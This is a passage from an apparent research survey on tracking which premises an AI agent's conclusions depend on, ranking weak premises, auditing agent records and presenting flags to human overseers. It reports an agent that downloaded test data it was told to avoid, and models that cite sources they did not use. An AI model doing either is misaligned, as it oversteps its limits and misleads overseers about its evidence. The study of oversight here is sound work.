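Yiqi Wang is the first author of the papers on Tether, StateGraph and PACMI, so their agreement on the value of dependency links is not independent confirmation. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from another team. In their system, a language model translates each turn of a conversation into operations such as "observe", "support" or "revise", and a conventional program keeps track of which claims depend on which. Before the agent uses a claim, the program checks that everything that claim depends on still stands.

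He and colleagues compared two ways of finding everything a withdrawn premise affects, with the true links supplied to both. Looking only at direct dependents gave the complete answer in 13 of 64 scenarios, while following the links to the end did so in all 64. GPT-4o was also right in all 64 when it read only the relevant chain, and in 61 when it read the full record of about 51,000 tokens. The main advantage of the link-following program here was speed, as it took less than a microsecond even after 2,000 turns.

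Results were more modest in a test on long conversations, where GPT-4o had to extract the links from the text. When the conversation had revised a premise of the answer, the system scored 0.249 and ordinary retrieval scored 0.202. When no premise had changed, the system scored 0.347 and ordinary retrieval scored 0.353, so the map of links helped only in the first case.

The rule that everything beneath a claim must stand is stricter than truth maintenance. If the map lists both E1 and E2 under C1, the failure of either blocks C1, even if the other is enough to support it. The program is therefore guaranteed to find exactly the recorded dependents, but some of them may still have support. The agent could keep the alternatives separate by recording C1 twice, once for each source.

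### Missing links and false links

A missing link leaves a failed conclusion in use, while a false link casts doubt on a sound one. Wang and colleagues measured both errors by altering Tether's links at random. When they removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the links, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the objects with an upstream failure. If each link is missing with probability *p*, a chain of *d* links has at least one gap with probability

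1 − (1 − *p*)ᵈ

At *p* = 10%, that is 27% for a chain of three. False links did not make the agent less safe, but adding 20% more links, all false, doubled the checks per unaffected object from 0.15 to 0.30.

False links do little harm in this test because the agent can check any object immediately and the answer is always right. The rule for rechecking outdated entries therefore also shows when to record a doubtful link. At the hospital, a check costs €50 and a wrong decision costs €10,000, so recording a link saves money on average if the probability that it is real exceeds 0.5%. The probability that the premise fails does not affect this threshold, because neither cost arises unless the premise fails.

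With such a low threshold, the agent would record almost every conceivable link and therefore check almost everything. For agents that must avoid even one failed publication, Wang and colleagues similarly recommend verifying everything as long as links may be missing.

False links do more harm when no check is available. If the agent simply discards a conclusion because of a false link, it loses whatever that conclusion was worth. StateGraph's counterfactual test and its search for alternative support are most useful in such cases. Marking the conclusion as uncertain does less harm than discarding it, if somebody can examine it later.

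### When to record the links

The best time to record a link is when the agent draws the conclusion. When the relation and the verdict came in the same message, Tether recovered 99.8% of the true links, and writing them increased the number of tokens used to maintain the memory by only 21%. The hospital's agent can record that the review behind E2 relies on E1 when it first reads the review and has the reference list in view. If it stores only "X causes fewer bleeds", the link is lost, and a later search is unlikely to recover it from the wording of the two entries.

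Inferring links later is still necessary for relations that arrive after the conclusion or that nobody states. It also lets the agent use knowledge it lacked at the time, such as learning a month later that two apparently separate trials used the same patients. Inferring links later seems much less reliable, given StateGraph's 62.5%, but that figure can't be compared directly with Tether's 99.8% because Tether's links were explicit and many of StateGraph's were not. No study has yet run the two approaches on the same histories.

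The two can also work together. In Tether's test with separate sessions, supplying every link the user had ever stated reduced the share of affected objects that the agent published from 9.1% to 0.2%. Much of that gain may be available without inferring anything new. Tether attaches links only to verdicts, so a relation that arrives later has no effect unless the writing model edits the old record. Wang and colleagues suggest storing links on the relation records. A program could then follow a relation regardless of when it arrived, as long as the model had written it down.

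## Finding the weak premises behind a decision

An agent can also follow the dependency graph in the other direction, from a decision down to its premises, before any of them has failed. Most stores hold too many doubtful entries to check them all before the hospital switches its patients to X, so the hospital has to choose which ones to check first.

### Need, doubt and cost

The choice depends on three quantities:

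- **Need.** How much support the decision loses if the premise fails. A load-bearing premise is one without which the decision loses its support altogether.
- **Doubt.** How likely the premise is to fail.
- **Cost.** What the hospital loses if it acts on the decision and the premise is false.

A premise is a weak point in a decision if the decision depends on it, it may well be false, and relying on it if it is false would have serious consequences. If the dependence, the chance of error, or the potential harm is close to zero, checking the premise can usually wait.

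A confidence score measures how doubtful a piece of evidence is, not how much a decision depends on it. If E5 and E6 describe the same tablet, at most one of them is true, so without a reason to favor either, neither can have a probability above 0.5. A list sorted from lowest confidence to highest would put them at the top. But D does not depend on either, because the hospital can decide to switch drugs before anyone settles the strength of the tablets. E1, a clinical trial, would come near the bottom of the list, although it is D's only evidence that X causes fewer bleeds.

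### The calculation for blood thinner X

Suppose that the journal has not retracted the trial and that the premises of D fail independently of one another. E1 holds with probability 0.9, E3 with 0.51 (the expiry estimate for a price recorded 60 days ago) and E4 with 0.6. E2 only repeats E1 and adds nothing. The probability that all the premises of D hold is

0.9 × 0.51 × 0.6 = 0.275

Setting a premise's probability to 1 and recalculating shows how much the result depends on that premise. If E3 were certain, the result would rise by 0.265 to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Suppose that acting on a wrong price costs €10,000 and acting on a wrong safety claim costs €1,000,000. E1 and E4 are both safety claims, because bleeds harm patients.

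| Premise | Probability that it holds | Gain from certainty | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 (price) | 0.51 | 0.265 | €10,000 | €4,900 |
| E4 (kidney patients) | 0.60 | 0.184 | €1,000,000 | €400,000 |
| E1 (trial) | 0.90 | 0.031 | €1,000,000 | €100,000 |

E3 ranks first by gain but last by expected loss, once the costs are included. When a decision needs all its premises, gain always ranks them from least to most certain, so the graph has so far only removed E5 and E6 from the list, and the rest of the information comes from the costs.

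The expected loss shows where a failure would hurt most, but checks also cost money. Confirming the price of X costs €50, so the hospital should do that even though E3 comes last. Checking E4 may cost little if the full trial report has a table on kidney patients. If it doesn't, only a new trial could settle the question, and that could easily cost more than €400,000. The hospital would then do better to leave kidney patients on their current drug.

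### What the invented numbers hide

No evidence supports E4, so the figure of 0.6 assigned to it has no basis. However, the ranking doesn't depend on the exact figure. E4 stays ahead of E1 as long as its probability of failure is above 10%, and ahead of E3 as long as that probability is above 0.49%. Testing the figures this way shows which ones the hospital needs to know accurately.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If the agent inferred E4 from the same trial as E1, fabricated data would undermine both. A closer connection between the two raises the probability that all the premises hold only from 0.275 to at most 0.306, so the connection is hard to detect from that figure. But one retraction would remove two of the three premises, so checking the trial would be more useful than the table suggests.

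The calculation also equates "all the premises hold" with "D is right". D could still be right if a premise is false, for example if X's price rises slightly but X remains cheaper. Even if every premise is true, D could be wrong because X reacts badly with another drug that many of the patients take. Nobody has entered that possibility in the store, so the table has no row or probability for it.

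### Shared origin as false corroboration

Suppose the agent wrongly treats E2 as an independent source that is as reliable as E1. C1 then fails only if both fail, and the probability for D becomes

(1 − 0.1 × 0.1) × 0.51 × 0.6 = 0.303

This is close to the correct 0.275, but the false corroboration greatly changes the trial's place in the ranking. It lowers the calculated gain from certainty about E1 from 0.031 to 0.003 and the calculated expected loss from a false C1 from €100,000 to €10,000, which understates the risk by nine-tenths.

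How much a second report is worth depends on how strongly its errors are tied to those of the first. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula by Clemen and Winkler for normally distributed errors. If *k* reports have errors with correlation *ρ*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reports. Three reports are worth 3 if *ρ* = 0, 1.5 if *ρ* = 0.5 and only 1 if they are copies.

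A model may recognise that two reports come from one trial and still give the second too much weight. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with groups of medical sources. For each of three groups, GPT-5.5 picked out the independent report in all ten direct questions. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it gave too much weight to the second report from the same trial in all five separate runs for each group. In later test groups, an instruction to group the reports by study reduced this error from four runs in five to none. The samples are very small, but the task is almost exactly that of E1 and E2.

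The instruction can also make answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports on a yes/no question, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how closely reports from one source depended on each other, so the correct probability was known exactly. Some prompts also told the models to count only the first report from each source. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability (the mean squared error rose by 0.044) because they ignored four useful reports out of six. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 cases, and its answers improved slightly. The rule made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

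The agent should therefore count E1 and E2 as one piece of evidence, because E2 adds nothing to E1. A second publication that follows the same patients for another year adds some information, so the agent should give it partial weight. Unlike these prompts, a real knowledge base does not include the degree of dependence between sources, so somebody has to estimate it.

### Finding the shared origin

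Similar wording is a poor guide to shared origin. In a controlled test reported in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a method for removing duplicates responded strongly to how reports were worded and barely at all to whether they shared an origin. Comparing meanings works better on simple copies. In a test by Li and colleagues, a rule based on similar text admitted 72% of reworded false copies, while grouping texts that imply each other reduced the share to 10%.

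Agents' claims can also share an origin when no text has been copied. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents with the same model family, document collection or tool may supply much less independent information than the number of messages suggests. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system modelled on the Islamic tradition of grading the chains through which reports were handed down. The system does not count agreement between chains that share a model family or an upstream source. It passed all eight tests in which agreement should not count, but its developers had not yet tested it on chains with naturally occurring weaknesses.

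In August 2026, Lin, Yuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Memory Majority*, proposed CAMA, a system that infers shared origins in a memory to which several agents write. It works in four steps:

1. The system retrieves ten entries, and a trained network assigns them to as many as six latent sources. An entry can belong partly to several. Recorded links between entries make it more likely that the network assigns them to the same source.
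2. Each latent source counts according to its clearest entry, so further copies add nothing.
3. The system averages the support within each source and weights the sources by estimated reliability.
4. If there are too few independent sources or the answer is still unclear, the system searches again with a different query or follows a recorded link to an entry's parent. It can do this up to three times.

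CAMA measures the effective number of sources as

*N* = 1 / Σ*p*²

where *p* is each latent source's share of the total. If nine entries repeat the finding of one trial and a tenth reports a different trial, there are two sources with *p* = 0.5 each, and *N* = 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. The nine copies no longer outvote the other trial. *N* does not reveal which trial is right.

The network reassigns the entries for each question, because two entries from one trial may report the same finding on bleeds while only one covers kidney patients. A fixed rule of one vote per trial would discard the finding on kidney patients.

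On a modified version of the benchmark MemoryAgentBench, CAMA found the correct answer in 71.2% of cases where copies outnumbered the correct evidence. The best competing method found it in 60.7% and majority voting in 33.5%. CAMA's score fell to 48.2% without the grouping into latent sources and to 63.4% without guidance from the recorded links. CAMA used about 4.6 times as many tokens as ordinary retrieval. Lin and colleagues made the copies themselves by paraphrasing and summarising existing entries, and they recorded every derivation. Shared origins are likely to be harder to infer in a knowledge base in actual use, for example when two trials have overlapping patients.

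If a system cannot tell whether the support for a finding is independent, it can send the finding to a person, but this adds review work. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) tested rules for promoting repeated findings from agent runs to permanent memory. On 35 labelled candidates, a rule that took dependence into account had a false-promotion rate of 11%, compared with 40% for a rule that checked only source and scope. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the first rule sent many more candidates to human review. Sending every finding with correlated support to review did about as well.

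### Retrieved, cited and influential evidence

The graph for D is correct only if the agent based its decision on the listed entries, and it may not have. Retrieved evidence is everything the system gave the model, cited evidence is what the answer names as its source, and influential evidence is evidence whose absence would have changed the answer. The agent could cite E1 even though its decision depended on a supplier's leaflet that it never mentions.

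Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, measure influence by removing one document at a time and generating the answer again. The score for document *r* is

*φ*(*r*) = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

Each change runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). A document counts as influential if its score reaches both the median for that question and a fixed minimum. Combining influence with citation gives four classes: cited and influential, cited but not influential, uncited but influential, and neither.

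In an example from Faizan and Alharthi, a model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents, so a check of the citations found no fault. But when Faizan and Alharthi removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn, they found that only one of the cited documents was influential and the other was weak, while seven uncited documents were influential. They suggest that passages about other American filmmakers had stabilized the answer.

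The example is weaker evidence than it looks. The mean score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the two "weak" documents must have averaged more than 0.8. Removing any document changed nearly all of the words. The score does not distinguish a new conclusion from a new wording of the old one, and a threshold at the median classes about half of the documents as influential whatever their scores. The model was also small, at 3 billion parameters. Faizan and Alharthi also ran their pipeline on 7,405 questions, where 53.5% of answers were correct and citations scored 71.6% against the expected sources. They switched off the removal test in that run because it required too much computation, so the finding about influence rests on this one question.

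For D, it would be better to record whether the recommendation changes and ignore changes in wording. Removing one entry at a time would still miss duplicates. If the agent has both E1 and E2, removing either leaves the claim about bleeds in place, so neither seems to matter. The test has to remove all entries with the same origin together, which requires already knowing their origin.

What replaces the missing evidence also matters. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares removing the evidence on an attribute with making the options equal on it. For E3, removing the evidence leaves the agent without a price for X, while setting the prices equal tells it that both drugs cost the same. An agent might hesitate without a price only because information is missing, so equal prices are a cleaner test of whether the price matters. The paper also records whether the attribute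 the model names as decisive changes along with its choice.

A reviewer may want to know both how much a piece of evidence influenced the model's answer and whether the decision needs it. D would lack support without E4 even if E4 had no influence on the answer, because a recommendation for all patients has to cover those with kidney disease. Withdrawing the leaflet would not weaken the recorded case for D, but if the leaflet strongly influenced the answer, that would be a reason to distrust the agent's account of how it decided.

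### How far to trust a link

In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues sort links by how they were created. The software that runs the agent can log a link directly, for example that the agent opened the price list before it wrote C2. A person or a model can infer a link afterwards, for example that C2 would have been different without the list. The agent can also declare a link by writing "according to E3". Declared links are the weakest of the three, because a model can cite passages it did not use and leave out ones it did.

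An inferred link deserves less trust than a logged one because it depends on judgment. The log records that the agent read E3, but finding out what the agent would have written without E3 requires running the step again without it. Whether E3 supports C2 is also a judgment. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the means to re-run steps and on human labelling, rather than on increasingly detailed logs.

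A link that the agent records while drawing a conclusion is still the agent's own claim, even if the agent had the evidence in context, so these links need spot checks too.

The risk calculation can assign a probability to a doubtful link. If the chance that D depends on E4 were only 0.5, the expected loss would fall from €400,000 to €200,000, and E4 would still rank first. If the link were missing from the graph, E4 would not appear in the table. For ranking premises, it is therefore safer to mark a doubtful link as inferred than to delete it.

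### Key assumptions checks and defeaters

Intelligence analysts have long used a standard exercise called a key assumptions check to find missing premises. A group writes down its conclusion and lists everything that must be true for it to hold, including what everyone has taken for granted. For each assumption, the analysts ask why they believe it, what could undermine it, and whether it was once true but no longer is. They keep the assumptions that would change the conclusion if they were false. During the Washington sniper attacks of 2002, many people were looking for a lone white man in a white van, but the attackers were two Black men in a blue car. Listing each part of the description separately would have given people a reason to ask what it was based on.

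For D, the exercise might reveal the assumption that the hospital's patients resemble those in the trial, or that the manufacturer can deliver enough tablets. Neither assumption is in the store, so checking the stored entries would not find it.

Safety engineers use a different method. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the argument, and engineers distinguish three kinds:

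| Kind | What it attacks | Example for X |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A second trial finds more bleeds with X |
| Undermining | The evidence | The investigators fabricated the data behind E1 |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The trial compared X with a drug that this hospital does not use |

The engineers try to eliminate each defeater and record those that remain. Undercutting defeaters account for doubt about the arrows in the graph, which the calculation above treated as certain. For example, even if E1 were true and current, C1 would not follow if the trial used a different comparison drug.

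The two methods find different weaknesses. A key assumptions check starts from the conclusion and is good at finding premises that nobody recorded, but it usually produces only a list. Defeaters need an argument that somebody has already written out, but they record which doubts people have dealt with, so a later reviewer can reopen one when new evidence arrives. Both methods depend on the participants' imagination, and neither produces probabilities, though both can show where the calculation needs one.

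*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) describes how an agent could use such arguments. A language model drafts a graph of claims, evidence and assumptions, and a conventional program decides whether the draft may enter the official record. Every claim must either cite evidence from a permitted class of source or be labeled an assumption and wait for human approval. If two claims conflict, the graph must show the conflict as a rebuttal. Under these rules, E4 could not enter as a plain claim if the agent's own notes are not a permitted source.

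The program checks that a pointer to evidence exists, but not that the evidence supports the claim, so E2 would pass as a second source for C1. Moghaddam presents a design with worked examples but no experiment, so it is unknown how often such a system would stop a bad argument or delay a good one.

### The right action for the wrong reasons

An experiment with MATRIX, a system that records which policies and facts each decision rests on, shows why a correct decision is weak evidence that its premises are sound. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) gave the small model Phi-4 five office scenarios and 13 records, some of them policies in force and others drafts, expired waivers or rules for a different department. An ordinary retrieval system chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but cited records that did not apply in six of them. With MATRIX, a separate model call first judged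 which records applied, and a program then tied the accepted ones to the decision. The actions were equally good, and no run cited a record that did not apply.

All six faulty runs came from the two scenarios, each repeated three times, in which no record in the collection settled the matter. The retrieval system seems to have cited something because it had to. MATRIX also used 1.4 times as many model calls after the shared search, so the extra calls may explain the improvement better than the record of dependencies does. When MATRIX made the additional judgment in every scenario instead of only when the model signalled a need for it, two of the 15 runs accepted an exception that did not apply.

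Salas also tested a rule that blocks a decision when a required kind of source is missing. In 12 runs with such a gap, Phi-4 never proposed passing the case to a person, while the rule did so every time. The rule raised no false alarms in 120 runs with complete records. For D, such a rule could require a trial or a regulator's assessment for any claim about kidney patients.

Salas had written both the rule and these cases. In a further test, separate AI sessions prepared 30 sets of records, and other sessions judged which were complete. The rule blocked all 30 sets, and its accuracy was 77% only because 23 of them were incomplete. A hospital that lists in advance the premises a decision must have should therefore test the list on both complete and incomplete cases, prepared by people who did not write the list.

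## Showing weak evidence to human overseers

Once the hospital's agent has found the weak premises behind D, a human overseer, perhaps the head pharmacist, has to decide whether to approve the switch to X, stop it or ask questions. The overseer may have only a few minutes to do so.

### What a useful notice contains

To act on a flag, an overseer needs to know five things: the decision, the premise at risk, the reason for doubt, what would change if the premise failed, and the cheapest check. For E4, the premise with the highest expected loss, a notice might look like this:

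| Item | Notice |
|---|---|
| Decision | Switch all patients from the current blood thinner to X |
| Premise at risk | "X is safe for kidney patients" (E4) |
| Reason for doubt | The agent wrote this note itself, and a search of the store found no evidence for or against it |
| If the premise is false | X could harm kidney patients, so they should stay on their current drug. The case for other patients does not change |
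| Cheapest check | Look for results on kidney patients in the full report of the trial behind E1 |

The notice lets the overseer approve the switch for everyone except kidney patients, as well as approve or reject D as a whole. It does not mean that E4 is false. The price of X (E3) needs no notice yet, because the agent can confirm it for €50 before asking for anyone's attention.

A full log would contain every search, message and file behind D, including the agent's reading of E4. But the problem with E4 is missing evidence, which the log wouldn't record, so the overseer would have to notice the gap without help.

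A single confidence score is quick to read but doesn't show which evidence is doubtful. For example, confirming the price would raise the score calculated earlier for D from 0.275 to 0.54 without changing the danger to kidney patients.

### Following a claim back to the records

An overseer who doubts the notice itself needs a way to reach the records behind it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a program that runs beside an agent's session and arranges its log so that a reviewer can start from a conclusion and work backwards. The resulting graph has three layers:

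- **Trace records** are the messages, tool calls and results of the session. A conventional program copies them and keeps their order.
- **Evidence nodes** combine records that belong together, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots have nodes of their own.
- **Workflow nodes** group the evidence nodes into phases, such as inspecting the data, running the analysis, checking it and stating a claim.

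Six kinds of link connect the nodes: "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked by" and "supports". In the hospital example, the agent's cost comparison uses the price list and supports C2. If the comparison had no "checked by" link, the overseer could see that the agent hadn't recorded any check of it.

In one of two demonstrations, an agent extended NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, with a function that finds a shortest path through a given series of points. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked up how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The finished code shows only one function, but the graph shows which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer can see how much "the tests pass" covers.

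A language model groups the records and draws the links between them. Kim, Miao and Liu warn that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible and treat the graph as an aid. They did not test whether reviewers find more errors with the graph than with an ordinary log. LEDGER also builds its graph from a single session, so if the agent wrote note E4 months ago, today's graph could show that the agent read the note but not how it came to write it.

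### Audits by AI and by people

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested in *DiscoveryAgent* whether detailed records help to find errors. In their system, AI agents test scientific hypotheses in rounds, and a scientist can choose or rewrite the hypothesis between rounds. The system saves its state after every step, and a separate audit agent can search these records and answer questions about them.

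The first experiment used only AI auditors. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report by DiscoveryAgent and falsified 25 of them, for example by changing a number or deleting a caveat. They made five such sets and did the same with reports by two other research systems. The auditor labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. On DiscoveryAgent's reports, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 of 0.965 when it could see the system's records and 0.268 when it could see only the report. Labeling every claim as misrepresented would give an F1 of 0.67, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have missed most of the falsified claims when it didn't have the records.

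The organisation of the records also affected whether audits caught changes. In a report by Kosmos, one of the other systems, the figure for data coverage was inflated from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the data summary referred to another file for the true figure. In the records of the third system, a coding agent, the evidence for a deleted warning was scattered over several experiments, and all three audits missed the deletion.

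All the falsified claims conflicted with the records, so this experiment did not measure how well an auditor finds errors in the records themselves. Audits did find a few such errors during real use. One audit found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, and identified the round in which this happened. The team went back to the state before that round and continued with stricter controls. Another audit found that the agent had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, which undermined the conclusion of that round.

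In the second experiment, eight people each had an hour to review a machine-written research paper into which Queen and colleagues had inserted 36 errors, leaving out the easy ones. Four participants had the paper and the code and were not allowed to use AI tools. The other four also had the saved records and the audit agent.

| Result | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
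| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the groups were tiny, and only one had an AI assistant. The result therefore doesn't show whether the saved records helped or whether any capable assistant would have done as well with the code alone. Even with the audit agent, people found fewer than 10% of the inserted errors on average. They also had to check the errors it reported. When one participant pointed to a figure that contradicted one of these reports, the agent withdrew its claim.

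An auditor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe this with a formula from reliability engineering. Let *γ* be the chance that a shared component, such as the model or its training data, makes the agent and all its auditors miss a fault together. Let *q* be the chance that an auditor misses it for some other reason. The chance that a fault escapes *k* such auditors is then

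*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*ᵏ

If *γ* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.2, one auditor misses 28% of faults and three miss 10.7%, but adding more auditors can't reduce the figure below 10%. A person who repeats the check shares none of these components, although people and models may still fail on the same hard cases. Nobody has measured *γ* for an agent and an auditor that share a model, so the formula shows why a different kind of reviewer is useful but not how much it helps.

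### What a tamper-evident record proves

An audit also relies on nobody having altered the records. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes a software library that makes alterations detectable. It stores each step of an agent's work as an event with a hash, a short code computed from the event's content. Any change to the content gives a different code. The hash of event *n* also covers its position and the hash of the event before it:

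*h*ₙ = *H*(*n*, contentₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone edits event 7, its content no longer matches *h*₇. If they also recompute *h*₇, it no longer matches the copy stored in event 8. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events, and the check detected every change, as expected from the construction. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

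The hash chain does not show whether the recorded events were true. If the agent stored E4 without evidence, the chain shows only that nobody has changed E4 since. A person who controls the storage can also alter an event and recompute every later hash to hide the change, unless somebody regularly deposits the latest hash with an independent party. Nakrani leaves that safeguard to future work.

An unaltered record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 web addresses in which 82 had to be left out because the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of such a page is correct but covers only the beginning. Similarly, the hospital's agent could hold an intact copy of the first half of a trial report whose table on kidney patients is in the second half. Ghanem and Al-Bander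 therefore want important records to state whether the reading was complete, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

### Whether people decide better

Better records and notices are useful only if they change what people do. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question, they saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time and came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

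| Shown with the answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong | Minutes per question (AI right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. With sources alone, people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The sources added about 11 seconds per question when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong.

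Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates in the table, showing sources alone leads to more correct decisions than showing both only if the AI is right less than 57% of the time. Most agents in use should be right more often than that. But sources alone may still be better if accepting a wrong recommendation is far worse than rejecting a right one, as with D.

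Even when the AI's answers came with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong ones. One reason is that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Another is that people opened a source in only 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Part of this gap may exist because people chose whether to click, and more careful people may have clicked more often.

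*Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that the sources may have worked mainly through their good reputation, since so few people clicked on them. The sources were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. A reputable source that adds nothing, such as E2, could have the same effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. A notice should therefore quote the relevant passage, so that the overseer can read it without opening a link.

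*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check facts that an AI has extracted from popular science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group of participants had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. People given the paragraphs worked faster than those given the full article and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them detected fewer errors. The model had been told to justify each extracted fact, so its explanations often justified errors. An agent that explains its own recommendation is doing much the same thing. For complex answers, the full article may still be the safer choice.

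In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people also rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself (30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, by chance. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The explanations concerned different questions, which may account for some of the difference in rejection rates. People still accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, so it seems worth flagging contradictions instead of relying on people to spot them, though the experiment did not include such flags.

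Showing people an AI's uncertainty has had mixed effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

| Display | Agreement with the AI | Other effect |
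|---|---|---|
| One score for the answer | No increase | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each step | No increase | Less confidence, and fewer web searches and visits to sources |
| Shading on words | Increased | – |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The questions were hard, and the models' confidence scores are often too high even when the answer is wrong. An earlier study described in *PaperTrail* (2026) found that marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down, so the effect of shading is still unclear.

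The result for individual steps is the most relevant to agents, because that display was a graph of a claim with its supporting and opposing arguments, much like the dependency graph for D. People who saw it checked less themselves, perhaps because they felt the checking had already been done. A notice that names a specific check might avoid this, but the experiment did not include one.

None of these experiments tested people overseeing an agent with memory. The participants judged separate answers, many of them wrong, within minutes of reading them. The hospital's overseer would spend months approving recommendations. Most would be sound, and some would rest on notes the agent wrote long before. We don't know how well people would catch a bad premise in that situation.

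### When to interrupt

Too many warnings can make people ignore all of them. In hospitals, where software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, this problem is called alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Overriding is often right, because many alerts do not matter for the patient concerned. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of useless alerts may also dismiss an important one. Overseers may come to ignore an agent's flags in the same way, because most flags can be false alarms when defects are rare.

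Making an alert harder to dismiss works, but it can do harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. Doctors gave up the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

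Sorting alerts by severity may be a better approach. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same set of alerts. Doctors accepted 29% of the alerts at the hospital where the software sorted them by severity and 10% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and accepting an alert isn't always the right decision.

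The hospital could apply one of three policies to the agent's flags:

| Policy | What reaches the overseer of D | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag | E3, E4, the conflict between E5 and E6, and flags from the rest of the store | Alert fatigue |
| Only load-bearing premises | E3 and E4 | Misses premises that the dependency graph lacks |
| Only irreversible actions | Perhaps nothing, since the hospital can switch patients back | Misses lasting harm from actions that look reversible |

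Under a policy of showing overseers the premises a decision depends on, the conflict between E5 and E6 would instead go to whoever fills the prescriptions. The policy for irreversible actions should consider consequences as well as the actions themselves, because the hospital can reverse the switch to X but not a serious bleed.

A sensible combination would have the agent do low-effort checks itself and interrupt the overseer only when its conclusion depends on a premise that is still in doubt and could cause lasting harm if false. The agent could list other flags for the overseer to review later. In *ARISMA*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) similarly recommend stricter human oversight as the consequences of a task grow, as part of a guideline for using AI in literature reviews. They consulted 21 experts on the guideline but did not test whether it prevents errors. An interruption should also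 show where the problem is. *VArify* (2026) points out that prompts designed to make people stop and think encourage reflection without locating the failure.

Interrupting people less often increases the risk that they take silence as a sign of safety. In *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. They missed more errors when the system failed to warn them than when they had no warning system.

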